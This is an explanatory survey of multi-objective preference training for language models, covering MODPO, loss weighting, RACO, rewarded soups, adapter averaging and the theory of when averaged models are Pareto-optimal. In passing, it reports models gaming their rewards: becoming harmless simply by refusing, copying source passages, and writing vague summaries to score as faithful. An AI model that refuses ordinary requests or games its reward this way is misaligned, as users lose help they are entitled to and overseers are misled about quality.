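| (0.5, 0.5) | 5 | 3.0 | −5 | −1.4 |
| (0.2, 0.8) | −4 | −4.4 | −20 | −13.0 |

The two losses agree here about which response is better, but they can disagree when one gap is very large. For example, one response may be slightly more helpful than another, with a gap of 1, but far more harmful, with a gap of −5. At preference weights of (0.8, 0.2), MODPO prefers the safe response (Δ = −2) and loss weighting prefers the harmful one (Δ = 3.5). Loss weighting uses the share of votes for each response, which cannot exceed 100%, so it penalizes a disastrous answer hardly more than one that everybody finds somewhat worse.

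### The experiments of 2023

Zhou and colleagues tested MODPO on two tasks, with language models of 7 billion parameters.

The safety task used 10,000 examples from BeaverTails, a dataset of provocative prompts whose responses carry separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. Zhou and colleagues set the preference weight on helpfulness to 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. In the first version of the experiment, two existing reward models supplied the preference labels and also scored the results, so the true rewards were known. They treated the KL divergence as a further quantity to minimize, and plotted each reward against both the KL divergence and the other reward.

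At β = 0.1, MODPO's front was at least as good as MORLHF's, with about the same KL divergence. MODPO did better on helpfulness, while MORLHF did slightly better on harmlessness. Zhou and colleagues suggest this is because a model can become harmless simply by refusing, a strategy that is easy to find with reinforcement learning. At β = 0.5, MODPO had a larger advantage but also somewhat higher KL divergence. MODPO beat DPO soups and loss weighting at both settings. Zhou and colleagues attribute loss weighting's weaker results partly to learning two objectives at once from separate, noisy sets of labels. The difference between averaging votes and averaging rewards may also have contributed.

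The second version used the human labels. GPT-4 judged the answers for harmlessness, and GPT-3.5 judged them for helpfulness because GPT-4's content policy ruled out scoring helpfulness on such prompts. MODPO again had the better front, measured by how often the judges preferred its answers to the reference model's.

The other task was long-form question answering, in which a model writes a paragraph from passages of Wikipedia. One dataset recorded which answers people preferred overall, and three existing reward models scored relevance, factual accuracy and completeness. Zhou and colleagues paired the overall preference with each of the three scores, giving the overall preference a weight of 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 or 1. MODPO beat MORLHF in all three pairings at a similar KL divergence. Its lead was largest for relevance and accuracy. The reward models for these two give each part of a sentence +1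 or −1, and such coarse scores may add noise to reinforcement learning. When the overall preference had little weight, some models copied passages from the source to avoid errors, as the summarizers of 2019 did.

There are two reasons to be cautious about these comparisons. The reward models that scored the question-answering results had also guided the training, so a policy that exploited their mistakes would have scored well. Zhou and colleagues also evaluated each model every tenth of an epoch and left out results that lay on no front. Each front therefore shows a method's best results, which makes every method look better than it is and may favor erratic methods most.

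MODPO's savings in compute are easier to interpret:

| GPU hours to train one policy | MODPO | MORLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 4.0 | 13.8 |
| Long-form question answering | 9.4 | 34.0 |

MORLHF takes about 3.5 times as many GPU hours as MODPO in both cases. A front with six settings on the safety task would take roughly 24 GPU hours with MODPO and 83 with MORLHF. These figures leave out the compute for the other reward models, which is needed only once.

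Zhou and colleagues also ran two tests with three criteria, using the ten combinations of preference weights in steps of one third. The first test combined relevance, accuracy and completeness, with random labels standing in for a preference dataset. Accuracy and completeness improved together, since copying the source helps both, so the second test replaced completeness with the overall preference. MODPO beat MORLHF by a large margin in that test. They didn't try more than three criteria or run a human evaluation, and both tasks involve single replies rather than conversations.

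### Where the method becomes expensive or unstable

MODPO makes each run cheaper but doesn't reduce the number of runs.

Ren, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *COS-DPO*, measured how training time adds up across trade-offs, comparing several methods with their own, which trains a single model for all of them. On a web-search ranking task with five objectives, training for eleven settings of the preference weights took 27,060 seconds with MODPO and 14,649 with loss weighting. A DPO soup took 6,062 seconds, because it needs only one run per objective. MODPO also had the smallest hypervolume of the three, meaning its front covered the least space beyond a fixed reference point. The ranking networks were tiny, so these results are weak evidence about language models.

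On language models, Ren and colleagues found MODPO's training unstable when the preference weight on criterion k was close to zero, and left the method out of their main comparison. The formula shows why. At β = 0.1 and w_k = 0.05, the margin multiplies a harmlessness gap of 1 by 19, so the argument of σ starts near 19 or −19. A pair then has either almost no effect on training or its maximum effect, which is twenty times the maximum at w_k = 1. Ren and colleagues also suspected that MODPO works poorly with prompt tuning, a technique that trains a few extra input vectors, which they had added to every method for fairness. Zhou and colleagues did not run into the worst of the problem, because they used the harmlessness model itself at a preference weight of zero and went no lower than 0.1 on question answering. A developer with preference labels for two criteria could let k be whichever has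 the larger preference weight, which would keep w_k at 0.5 or above but require one more reward model.

In the same experiments, the simpler methods ranked differently on the two models. With a 7-billion-parameter model, loss weighting had a larger hypervolume than a DPO soup (0.169 against 0.143) but took 94,156 seconds, compared with 17,139 for the soup. With the much smaller GPT-2, the soup had the larger hypervolume (0.184 against 0.177). These scores measured how well the models predicted held-out preference labels, not the quality of the text they generated.

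### Conflicting preference labels

A pair of responses has *conflicting preference labels* when two criteria favor different responses. In *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that helpfulness and harmlessness disagreed on 53.83 percent of pairs in BeaverTails. In HelpSteer, which rates answers on several qualities, 11.86 percent of pairs had a conflict among three objectives, and 17.94 percent had one among five.

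With loss weighting, if the two criteria favor different responses in a pair, their DPO losses pull Δ in opposite directions. The weighted sum of the losses is lowest where σ(βΔ) equals the preference weight of the first criterion. At equal weights, Δ = 0, so the pair doesn't move the policy away from the reference model. At weights (0.8, 0.2) and β = 0.1, Δ = 13.9, so the policy strongly favors the response that wins on the first criterion, however small its advantage.

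To measure the harm from conflicting labels, Li and colleagues drew training sets of equal size in which 0, 30, 60 or 90 percent of pairs had such labels. They trained MODPO and DPO soups on BeaverTails and on HelpSteer, with correctness and verbosity as the HelpSteer objectives. More conflict lowered the front in every case. With 90 percent conflict, the front of the DPO soups came close to the performance of the model before preference training. A stronger starting model raised the scores, but conflict still lowered them.

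Li and colleagues attribute the losses to contradictory training signals, but that can't be the whole explanation. Each expert in a DPO soup trains on the labels for only one criterion, so it never receives opposite signals about a pair. The conflict rate still affects what the expert learns. If the more helpful response is nearly always the more harmful one, an expert trained on helpfulness also learns to be harmful. In data without conflict, the preferred response is better on both criteria. However, the fronts trained on data with less conflict covered a narrower range of trade-offs, so a developer who discards all conflicting pairs may get better policies but less choice between them.

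Li and colleagues therefore kept the conflicting pairs and, for each one, looked for a third response that dominates both originals. They first train one DPO expert per objective and sample responses from mixtures of the experts. They then have the models criticize and rewrite the samples, and keep a rewritten response only if it scores higher than both originals on every objective under the experts' implied rewards. A final round of DPO trains the experts to prefer the new response to each original. On BeaverTails, this raised the average helpfulness reward by 2.1 and the average harmlessness reward by 3.0 over the baselines.

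The filter uses estimated rewards, which can be wrong. On BeaverTails, the new responses were more harmless than the originals but scored 0.4 lower on helpfulness than the responses annotators had judged more helpful, so on average they did not dominate the originals. When Li and colleagues ran the procedure on pairs without conflict, it brought no gain and sometimes did worse than skipping the extra training. In the same study, MODPO generally beat DPO soups and loss weighting, which is independent support for the 2023 comparison.

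### Changing the gradient step

In *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) kept the labels unchanged and changed how each training step combines the objectives. Their method, RACO, computes a DPO loss for each objective and the gradient of each loss, which is the direction in parameter space that increases the loss fastest. Loss weighting moves the parameters in the direction opposite to the weighted sum of the gradients. If the gradients conflict, that step can improve one objective while worsening another, even when a nearby step would improve both.

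RACO corrects the weighted gradient using conflict-averse gradient descent, which searches within a limited distance of that gradient for the direction that is best for the worst-affected objective. Chen and colleagues found that when the preference weights were unequal, this correction too strongly favored the objective the user cared less about. They therefore cap each objective's share of the correction at its preference weight.

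They prove that any point the method converges to is a critical point of the weighted loss, where its gradient is zero, and is also Pareto-critical (another name for Pareto-stationary). With positive preference weights, the second property follows from the first, and ordinary loss weighting has the same kind of stopping points. The theorem shows that the correction does not harm convergence. Any advantage must come from which critical point training reaches or how it gets there, and only experiments can show such an advantage.

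One experiment used 92,858 pairs of Reddit summaries labeled for quality and brevity, and the two labels conflicted in 60 percent of the pairs. At unequal preference weights, loss weighting and AMoPO, another method that uses no reward models, generally improved the favored objective at the expense of the other, while RACO improved both. Across five settings of the weights, RACO had the best front with both the 4-billion-parameter and the 8-billion-parameter model. The experiment measured how strongly a model favored the right response in held-out pairs, which is only indirect evidence of the quality of the summaries it writes.

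Other experiments did score generated text. On BeaverTails, RACO had a better front for helpfulness and harmlessness with each of four models. When harmlessness had most of the preference weight, RACO's answers were slightly less harmless than the other methods' but much more helpful. Chen and colleagues tuned the limit on the correction separately for different models, between 0.4 and 0.8.

Neither set of experiments includes MODPO. Chen and colleagues compare RACO with loss weighting and AMoPO. They exclude MODPO partly because, by their description, it needs separate reward models for each choice of preference weights. In the 2023 MODPO procedure, however, the developer trains the reward models only once and trains a new policy for each choice of weights. RACO also needs a new training run for each trade-off. Whether RACO beats MODPO on the same data remains an open question.

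*MINT* (2026) drops preference weights. It selects the preference pairs for training by each response's lowest score across the objectives, which applies the Chebyshev idea to single responses. Without weights to vary, a developer has no obvious way to produce a range of policies.

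## How does a rewarded soup work?

MODPO and RACO need a new training run for every trade-off, whereas a rewarded soup needs only one run per reward. Averaging the experts' parameters then gives any number of trade-offs without further training. The averaged models are not guaranteed to perform well, because a network's output is not a linear function of its parameters.

### The recipe

Rame and colleagues proceed as follows.

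1. Take one instruction-following model as the starting point for every expert.
2. Run reinforcement learning once for each reward, changing only the reward between runs. This gives n experts with parameters θ₁, …, θₙ.
3. Pick mixing coefficients λ₁, …, λₙ, which are non-negative and sum to 1, and compute the averaged parameters λ₁θ₁ + … + λₙθₙ.
4. Repeat step 3 for many choices of the coefficients, score each soup on validation prompts, and keep the one that does best by the user's preferences.
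5. Answer all further prompts with that one model.

Step 4 requires generating and scoring some text, but no training. A developer who already knows the user's preference weights can skip the search and use them as the mixing coefficients. Rame and colleagues tried both approaches on image captioning, and each came close to the best available soup. In step 5, the soup is the same size as one expert, so it takes no more compute to run.

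The name comes from *model soups*, an earlier technique that averages models trained on the same objective with different settings, usually to get one more accurate model. On captioning, averaging such models covered only a small part of the front. The experts need to be trained on different rewards for their averages to offer different trade-offs.

### A network with two parameters

Suppose a network has only two parameters, u and v, and ignores the prompt. It gives the responses A, B and C with probabilities proportional to eᵘ, eᵛ and 1. As in the earlier example, A scores (1, 0) and B scores (0, 1), but C now scores (0.7, 0.7), a good compromise. The reference model has u = v = 0, so it gives each response a third of the time.

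With a KL penalty of β = 0.1, training on the first reward alone leads to the parameters (u, v) = (3, −7), and training on the second alone leads to (−7, 3). An equal soup averages them, giving u = (3 − 7)/2 = −2 and v = (−7 + 3)/2 = −2. The last column of the table gives the expected rewards from picking one of the two experts at random, with probabilities equal to the soup's weights.

| Share of expert 1 | Soup's parameters (u, v) | Probability of A, B, C | Soup's rewards | Coin flip's rewards |
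|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, −7) | 0.95, 0.00, 0.05 | (0.986, 0.033) | (0.986, 0.033) |
| 0.75 | (0.5, −4.5) | 0.62, 0.00, 0.38 | (0.883, 0.267) | (0.748, 0.271) |
| 0.5 | (−2, −2) | 0.11, 0.11, 0.79 | (0.657, 0.657) | (0.509, 0.509) |

The equal soup answers C 79 percent of the time, although each expert answers C only 5 percent of the time. Choosing an expert by coin flip would still give C only 5 percent of the time, because every answer would come from one of the experts.

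In this example, every soup is exactly the policy that MORLHF would find if the preference weights equaled the mixing coefficients. This holds because the probabilities depend on u and v in a simple way. In a real network, each layer's parameters multiply the previous layer's outputs, so the match is no longer exact.

### Averaging only the adapters

Developers often fine-tune a large model without changing most of its parameters. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced the most common method, low-rank adaptation, which freezes each large parameter matrix W₀ and learns a correction to it, the product BA. If W₀ is d × k, then B is d × r and A is r × k, where the rank r is very small. B starts at zero, so training begins from the original model.

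The pair of small matrices is called an adapter. For the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, Hu and colleagues reduced the stored size of a fine-tuned version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. One hundred versions sharing one base model would take about 354 gigabytes in total, instead of 35 terabytes.

This suits rewarded soups well. Because the mixing coefficients sum to 1, the average of the experts' matrices is

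Σ λᵢ (W₀ + BᵢAᵢ) = W₀ + Σ λᵢ BᵢAᵢ.

The developer stores one full model and a small adapter for each reward, and averages only the adapters' corrections to the weights. Adding this average to W₀ gives an ordinary model that runs at normal speed.

It matters that the average is over the products BᵢAᵢ. A tempting shortcut is to average the B matrices and the A matrices separately, which keeps the adapter small. With two experts and equal shares, this gives

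¼ (B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁).

The last two terms combine one expert's B with the other's A, a pairing that neither training run used. Suppose each matrix is a single number, with B₁ = A₁ = 2 and B₂ = A₂ = −2. Both experts make the same correction, 4, but the separately averaged factors are both zero, so the shortcut makes no correction. According to *LoRA Merging with SVD*, such cross terms lower performance, and averaging the products works better. However, a sum of n products can have n times the rank, so the merged adapter is larger. AdapterHub's *Merging Adapters*, the documentation of an open-source library, has formulas for both methods and for compressing the averaged product back into two small matrices. Rame and colleagues used LoRA for their language models but do not specify which average they took.

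A soup takes no extra compute to run, but serving many different soups at once can be less efficient. Servers usually process many users' prompts together in a batch, and Hu and colleagues point out that this is awkward when the prompts need different adapters that have already been merged into the model. A company with a different soup for each user would either run smaller batches or keep the adapters separate and accept some delay.

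### Linear mode connectivity

Rame and colleagues rest their method on two assumptions, which they call working hypotheses. Write R_k(θ) for the average score on reward k of the policy with parameters θ. The first hypothesis is that, for every reward k and every choice of mixing coefficients,

R_k(λ₁θ₁ + … + λₙθₙ) ≥ λ₁R_k(θ₁) + … + λₙR_k(θₙ).

That is, on every reward, the averaged model scores at least as high as the average of the original models' scores. The idea comes from supervised learning, where two trained networks are *linearly mode-connected* if the loss stays low all along the straight line between their parameters. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) allows a small rise in loss and names a shared pre-trained starting point as the most important condition for this connectivity. *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026) measures failure by the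 loss barrier, which is the highest loss on the line minus the average loss at its ends.

The right-hand side of the inequality is the expected score from choosing one expert at random, with probability λᵢ of choosing expert i. The hypothesis is therefore that a soup does at least as well as this random choice on every reward. A soup that only matched the random choice would still be useful to somebody who wants each answer to be a compromise and doesn't want to keep several models loaded.

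The two-parameter network fails the inequality as written. At a share of 0.75, the soup scores 0.267 on the second reward, below the coin flip's 0.271. But the soup gains 0.135 on the first reward, and its front lies well above the straight line between the experts. Rame and colleagues test their hypothesis by checking whether the front lies above that line. This condition is weaker than the inequality, but it is the one that matters to a user who can choose λ freely.

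If C scored only (0.4, 0.4), as in the earlier example, even the weaker condition would fail. The experts would have parameters (6, −4) and (−4, 6), and the equal soup would score 0.484 on each reward, below the 0.500 from the coin flip.

Linear mode connectivity can hold for one measure and fail for another in the same averaged models. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) describes averages of a base model and a version fine-tuned to predict which images people prefer. The averaged models' accuracy at predicting preferences was above the straight line between the two original models' scores, but their accuracy on visual understanding was below it. A developer who checks a soup only on its training rewards could miss such a loss.

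### Covering the Pareto front

The second working hypothesis is that the soups reach every point on the Pareto front. For every Pareto-optimal policy that the training procedure could produce, with parameters θ\*, there are mixing coefficients such that

R_k(λ₁θ₁ + … + λₙθₙ) = R_k(θ\*) for every reward k.

If this is true, any user whose preferences are a weighted sum of the rewards can get the best attainable policy from some soup. This is a much stronger claim than that a soup does as well as a coin flip. Because the true front is unknown, Rame and colleagues can test the hypothesis only against MORLHF, which may itself fall short of the front. Their proof that both hypotheses approximately hold covers only a simplified setting, where each reward is a quadratic function of the parameters.

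### The language experiments of 2023

Rame and colleagues started from LLaMA-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that they had already fine-tuned to follow instructions. They trained the experts with PPO and LoRA adapters, using reward models that other developers had published.

| Task | Rewards |
|---|---|
| Summaries of Reuters news | Completeness; faithfulness to the article |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | Completeness; faithfulness to the post |
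| Answers to Stack Exchange questions | Two models of general answer quality |
| Movie reviews | The same two models |
| Replies as a helpful assistant | Two, and in one test four, models of general answer quality |

In the two-reward experiments, the soups' front lay above the straight line between the experts and passed through the point MORLHF reached at equal preference weights. Rame and colleagues ran MORLHF across a range of preference weights only on the two summarization tasks, where the two fronts had much the same shape.

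Rame and colleagues compared those fronts by hypervolume, measured as the area between a front and an ideal point beyond it, so a lower number is better. On the Reuters summaries, the soups scored 0.367 and MORLHF 0.340, which is about 7 percent better. On the Reddit summaries, the soups scored 1.176 and MORLHF 1.186, which is practically a tie. The soups needed two training runs per task. Rame and colleagues also computed the average reward over users whose preference weights are spread evenly between the two rewards, and found that MORLHF needed far more than two runs to match the soups.

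The rewards used in these experiments make them easier than the problem that motivates the method. In three of the five tasks, all the reward models score whether an answer is adequate and differ mainly in their architecture and training. The assistant task takes its prompts from data on helpfulness and harmlessness, but no expert was trained on a harmlessness reward. Completeness and faithfulness are the only pair of rewards that obviously conflict.

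### How a summary changes with the mixing coefficient

One of the Reuters articles is about vigilante mobs in Malawi that killed people they suspected of being vampires. Rame and colleagues print a summary of it from each of eleven soups, ranging from the completeness expert (λ = 0) to the faithfulness expert (λ = 1).

At λ = 0, the summary covers the killings and the response of the United Nations and the American embassy, which declared certain areas off limits, but it stops mid-sentence. Between 0.2 and 0.4 it also gives the death toll of nine, which it omits at 0.5. By 0.8 it no longer mentions the embassy or the United Nations either, and at λ = 1 the whole summary is "Malawi vigilante violence has caused widespread panic and death."

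The faithfulness expert seems to have learned to avoid mistakes by writing short, vague summaries. The soups in between write normal English, and across many summaries their perplexity (a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model) lay between the two experts' values. But the content does not change evenly. The summaries at 0 and 0.1 are nearly identical, and the death toll appears only in the middle of the range, not in either expert's summary. In the summaries from 0.5 to 0.8, the mobs arrest suspected vampires, while at 0.9 the authorities arrest suspected members of the mobs. A higher average faithfulness score does not guarantee that a particular fact is correct.

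### Captions, images and a simulated runner

Rame and colleagues found similar results outside language, with some clear exceptions. For image captions scored by overlap with human captions, soups and weighted-sum training had the same hypervolume, 0.140, on a precision-focused score (BLEU1) and a recall-focused one (ROUGE). When they replaced ROUGE with METEOR, which also credits synonyms, weighted-sum training did better. In image generation, soups of two experts with different aesthetic rewards did better than weighted-sum training. This reversed when they added a third reward for avoiding unsafe images, which tended to give higher scores to lower-quality images. For a simulated humanoid trained for speed, with or without a penalty on large movements, weighted-sum training at equal preference weights did slightly better than any soup. They conclude that soups do best when the rewards are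 similar and worse when they are antagonistic.

In one captioning experiment, soups of two experts missed some attainable policies, so they did not cover the whole front. Rame and colleagues got a better front when they added a third model, trained on the equally weighted sum of BLEU1 and ROUGE, and interpolated weights from one expert to the other through it. This suggests that a developer with enough computing power for three or four runs on two rewards can train some experts on mixtures of the rewards and average the weights of neighboring models.

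### Personalized Soups

The 2023 experiments on LLaMA measured reward scores and text quality, but not whether people preferred the soups' answers. Later that year, in *Personalized Soups*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023) asked people which answers they preferred. The study used three criteria, each with two opposite preferences. An answer could suit an elementary school pupil or a PhD student, be concise or very informative, and be friendly or unfriendly. Each simulated user holds one preference per criterion, which makes eight combinations.

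Jang and colleagues started from Tulu-7B, an instruction-following model built on LLaMA-7B. They used GPT-4 as the annotator to compare responses to 10,000 prompts according to one preference at a time. They trained six experts with PPO and LoRA, one per preference, and for each user averaged the parameters of the three experts that matched the user's preferences. They never averaged experts for opposite preferences, such as friendly and unfriendly.

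The main baseline was a single model trained on all eight combinations. It received the three preferences as sentences in the prompt, and its reward was the average of the three scores. The other baselines included ordinary RLHF and the original model with the preferences added to its prompt. Judges compared two models' answers on each of the three preferences, and the model that did better overall won. The win rates exclude ties.

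| Average win rate against all other methods | GPT-4 as judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Personalized soups | 55.2% | 55.3% |
| Single model trained on all combinations | 52.5% | 58.7% |
| Original model with preferences in the prompt | 51.7% | 44.7% |
| Ordinary RLHF | 43.6% | 46.7% |

In direct comparisons, GPT-4 preferred the soups to the single model 53 percent of the time, and the 24 human judges did so 44 percent of the time. Neither result is decisive. With the human judges, the soups had 67 wins, 86 losses and 87 ties, and a split that uneven would not be unusual if the two methods were equally good. For several other pairs, the paper's main table and its appendix give different human win rates, so the averages in the table are less precise than they look. Jang and colleagues also chose the version of each policy by its reward on the same 50 prompts they later used for evaluation.

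The stronger argument for soups is that adding a preference takes less training. When Jang and colleagues added two styles, sassy and sarcastic, the number of combinations rose to 16. They trained two more experts for the soups but had to retrain the single model on all 16 combinations. GPT-4 then preferred the soups to the single model in 59 percent of comparisons.

When GPT-4 judged which answers were better in general, it preferred ordinary RLHF to all the personalized methods and rated the soups about equal to the original model. None of the experts was trained for accuracy, and some of the published answers are less accurate as a result. When asked whether a banana is a fruit or a herb, one soup, built for elementary, informative and sassy answers, responded with a story about ancient Greeks and Romans using bananas to deliver love letters. The paper doesn't include the other methods'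 answers to that question, so the averaging may not be the cause.

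## When does mixing parameters give a Pareto-optimal model?

Rewarded soups roughly matched MORLHF on summaries and fell behind it when the rewards conflicted. Rame and colleagues explain both results with a simplified theory of how rewards depend on a model's parameters. Under one condition, the averages of the experts are exactly the Pareto-optimal models, and under a weaker condition they are nearly Pareto-optimal. Later researchers constructed networks in which averaging fails, and others trained the experts differently to bring their averages closer to the front.

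### Rewards with equal curvature in all directions

Suppose each reward is highest at its own expert's parameters θᵢ and falls with the squared distance from them:

Rᵢ(θ) = Rᵢ(θᵢ) − ηᵢ ‖θ − θᵢ‖².

A plot of such a reward over two parameters looks like an upside-down bowl with the expert at the top. The *curvature* ηᵢ sets how fast the reward falls away from the expert, and here it is the same in every direction.

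If a model's parameters lie off the line segment between two experts, moving the model to the nearest point on the segment brings it closer to both experts and raises both rewards, so the model was not Pareto-optimal. Moving along the segment brings the model closer to one expert and further from the other, which raises one reward and lowers the other. The Pareto-optimal models are therefore exactly the points on the segment, which are the rewarded soups. With more experts, the same argument applies to the set of all their weighted averages.

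Rame and colleagues also derive which average is best for given preference weights. The weighted sum of rewards is highest where its gradient is zero:

Σ wᵢηᵢ(θ − θᵢ) = 0, so θ\* = Σ wᵢηᵢθᵢ / Σ wᵢηᵢ.

This is an average of the experts with mixing coefficients proportional to wᵢηᵢ. The best coefficients equal the preference weights only if all the curvatures are the same.

For example, let a model have one parameter, with the first expert at 0 and the second at 1. The curvatures are 1 and 3, and the preference weights are equal. If λ is the second expert's share, the soup's parameter is also λ, and its weighted sum falls short of the experts' own best scores by

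0.5 · λ² + 0.5 · 3 · (1 − λ)².

The shortfall is smallest, 0.375, at λ = 0.75. Setting λ equal to the preference weight, 0.5, gives a shortfall of 0.5. The second reward falls three times as fast as the first, so the best compromise is closer to the second expert.

### How the scale of a reward changes the best mixture

A curvature of 3 can reflect the units of a reward. If both rewards have curvature 1 and a developer multiplies the second by 3, its curvature becomes 3. The experts stay where they were, because scaling a reward does not move its maximum. With equal preference weights, a soup with λ = w stays at 0.5, but the best mixture moves to 0.75.

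Rescaling a reward does not change the set of soups, so the error affects a developer who uses a user's preference weights directly as mixing coefficients, but not one who looks at the whole front and picks a point.

The remedy is to measure the rewards' scales. Let Δ₁ be the amount by which the first expert beats the second on the first reward, and Δ₂ the amount by which the second expert beats the first on the second reward. For two quadratic rewards, Rame and colleagues show that the best share for the second expert is

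λ = w₂Δ₂ / (w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂).

The gaps in the example are 1 and 3, which gives 0.75 again. A developer can estimate both gaps by scoring the two experts on validation prompts. Dividing each reward by its gap beforehand makes λ = w the right choice.

With a KL penalty, rescaling a reward also changes the expert trained on it. Multiplying the reward by 3 has the same effect on the expert as dividing the penalty coefficient β by 3, so the expert ends up further from the reference model.

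### One coefficient for all parameters

A real reward is likely to be more sensitive to some parameters than to others. Rame and colleagues allow for this by giving reward i a separate curvature ηᵢʲ for each parameter j. The best model for given preference weights then still lies between the experts on every parameter, but not at the same proportion. With preference weight w on the second reward and 1 − w on the first, the best share of the second expert's value for parameter j is

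λʲ = wη₂ʲ / ((1 − w)η₁ʲ + wη₂ʲ).

A soup has to use one λ for all parameters. Its loss is a weighted average of the squared differences between λ and each parameter's best share, so the loss grows as the best shares vary more.

Consider two parameters, with the first expert at (0, 0) and the second at (1, 1). The first reward has curvature 10/11 on the first parameter and 1/11 on the second, and these curvatures are swapped for the second reward. Each expert scores 1 on its own reward and 0 on the other. At equal preference weights, the best soup is (0.5, 0.5), which scores 0.75 on both rewards. The best model at those weights is about (0.09, 0.91), which scores 0.917 on both. It takes each parameter mostly from the expert whose reward depends more on it, which no soup can do.

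Rame and colleagues bound the loss in terms of M, the largest ratio between the two rewards' curvatures on any one parameter. When both gaps equal 1, the loss is at most

w²(1 − w)²(M − 1)² / (w(1 − w)(M − 1)² + M).

At equal preference weights this simplifies to (M − 1)² / (4(M + 1)²). The best soup scores 0.75 whatever M is, and a random choice between the experts scores 0.5.

| Largest curvature ratio M | Range of best shares across parameters | Most the soup can lose | Highest score any model could reach |
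|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.750 |
| 2 | 0.33 to 0.67 | 0.028 | 0.778 |
| 10 | 0.09 to 0.91 | 0.167 | 0.917 |

The example with two parameters has M = 10 and loses exactly 0.167, so the bound cannot be tightened. The bound approaches 0.25 as M grows.

A large M does not always mean a large loss. For example, if the second reward's curvature is three times the first's on every parameter, M is 3, but the more general bound, which allows unequal gaps, gives a loss of zero. Souping causes a loss only when the two rewards depend on different parameters.

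Using different mixing coefficients for different parameters would remove the loss. Rame and colleagues suggest setting them from the Fisher information, which measures how sensitive a model's outputs are to each parameter. They consider the main obstacle to be computing it for networks with billions of parameters.

### How well the assumptions fit language models

The theory treats each reward as quadratic, which is a reasonable approximation close to a given point. These quadratics are concave, so they cannot represent a reward that drops between two experts and then rises again. They also imply that the reward of an averaged model is never below the average of the experts' rewards. In the previous section's two-parameter network, the equal soup did worse than a coin flip between the experts when the compromise response scored only 0.4. The theory rules out that outcome, so its bound does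 not apply to experts far enough apart for it to happen.

The theory also assumes that each expert maximizes its reward, whereas RLHF experts maximize reward minus a KL penalty. The derivation still holds with penalized rewards because the preference weights sum to 1, so the weighted sum of the penalized rewards equals the weighted sum of the rewards minus the same penalty. The penalty adds the same curvature to each reward, so a larger β should bring M closer to 1, though the experts will also have learned less.

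The larger problem is that training may stop well before an expert reaches the highest reward it could, leaving it worse at its own reward than a model trained on a mixture of rewards. In *Bone Soups*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a question-answering model on factuality alone. Its KL divergence rose quickly and reached the threshold for stopping the run early. A model trained mostly on factuality, with some relevance and completeness mixed in, ended up more factual.

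The bound covers only two rewards, while the result for equal curvature holds for any number. Rame and colleagues got good results from averaging four language experts and, separately, five captioning experts, but those tests don't show how far the averages fall short of Pareto-optimal models.

Finally, the theory compares soups with the true Pareto front, while the experiments compare them with MORLHF. Soups sometimes beat MORLHF, so MORLHF cannot have found the true front in those cases. Rame and colleagues suspect that averaging reduces the random variation between training runs, as it does in ordinary model soups. If so, a soup can match MORLHF while both fall well short of the best attainable scores.

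### Shared starts and short distances

A shared pre-trained starting point helps because it keeps the experts close together, and Rame and colleagues note that linear mode connectivity fails for networks trained from scratch. To test whether longer training would pull the experts too far apart, they doubled it, from two to four passes over the data for news summaries and from six to twelve for captions. The soups' fronts stayed good throughout. Rame and colleagues concluded that the shared start is the only condition, but doubling a short run is a mild test of that.

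More recent work supports the need for a common starting point. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) observes that linear connectivity typically appears when two models share the early part of their training, or when the units of one network are reordered to match the other's. Without either, the midpoint between two networks often has a much higher loss. *Task Vector Descent* (2026) adds that large pre-trained language models are a promising setting because they have many more parameters than they need, but that this does not guarantee that arbitrary fine-tuned versions can be merged safely.

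A shared starting point may not be enough. *SMAC* (2026) studied simulated control tasks in which a policy learns first from a fixed record of past behavior and then by acting. It reports that, with existing algorithms, the policies before and after the second stage are not linearly connected, even though the second stage starts from the first policy. This result may not carry over to language models, which have much more surplus capacity than the control networks.

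Researchers have since tested language models for linear connectivity after reinforcement learning, with mixed results:

- *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) compared models trained with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm for reasoning, and models trained with evolution strategies, which try out random changes to the parameters. At shares of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, the averaged models stayed close to or above the straight line between the endpoints' accuracies.
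- *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (2026) averaged LoRA corrections from several methods that learn from stored solutions to math problems. Averages of some pairs changed steadily from one end to the other. Between a model trained with a method called RIFT and one trained with DPO, the loss on the correct answer rose steeply past the midpoint, from 3.82 to 7.06 to 8.64. The DPO model writes much longer solutions, which inflates this measure, though the paper concludes that averaging destroys the solution even allowing for that.
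- *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) interpolated between code-writing models that had passed through reinforcement learning with stricter and looser checks on their programs. It describes rewarded soups as the closest earlier result.

In the first two tests, the averaged models had learned the same kind of task by different methods. A rewarded soup averages models trained by the same method to pursue different goals, and conflicting goals are the harder case. The code-writing experiment is closer to that case, but a strict check and a loose check of the same program largely agree.

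*Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) trains one expert to generate dangerous traffic scenarios and another to generate realistic ones. It gives a theorem that bounds how far a model made by averaging the experts' parameters falls short of the best model. The theorem assumes linear mode connectivity, so it doesn't show when connectivity holds.

### Antagonistic rewards

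On captioning, soups matched weighted-sum training for BLEU1 and ROUGE but did worse for BLEU1 and METEOR. Rame and colleagues also tried ROUGE with BLEU4, which checks for matching sequences of four words, and there soups did clearly better. Soups did better when the two rewards were more alike. BLEU4 is closer to ROUGE than BLEU1 is, and METEOR is the outlier, since training on it lowered the other scores. However, these are only three pairs of rewards on one task.

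The same pattern appeared in image generation when the team added the safety reward that tended to favor poor images. They offer two explanations. Experts with opposed rewards may end up further apart, which could break linear mode connectivity. Opposed rewards may also depend on the parameters more differently, which raises M and loosens the bound. They measured neither quantity, so both explanations remain conjectures.

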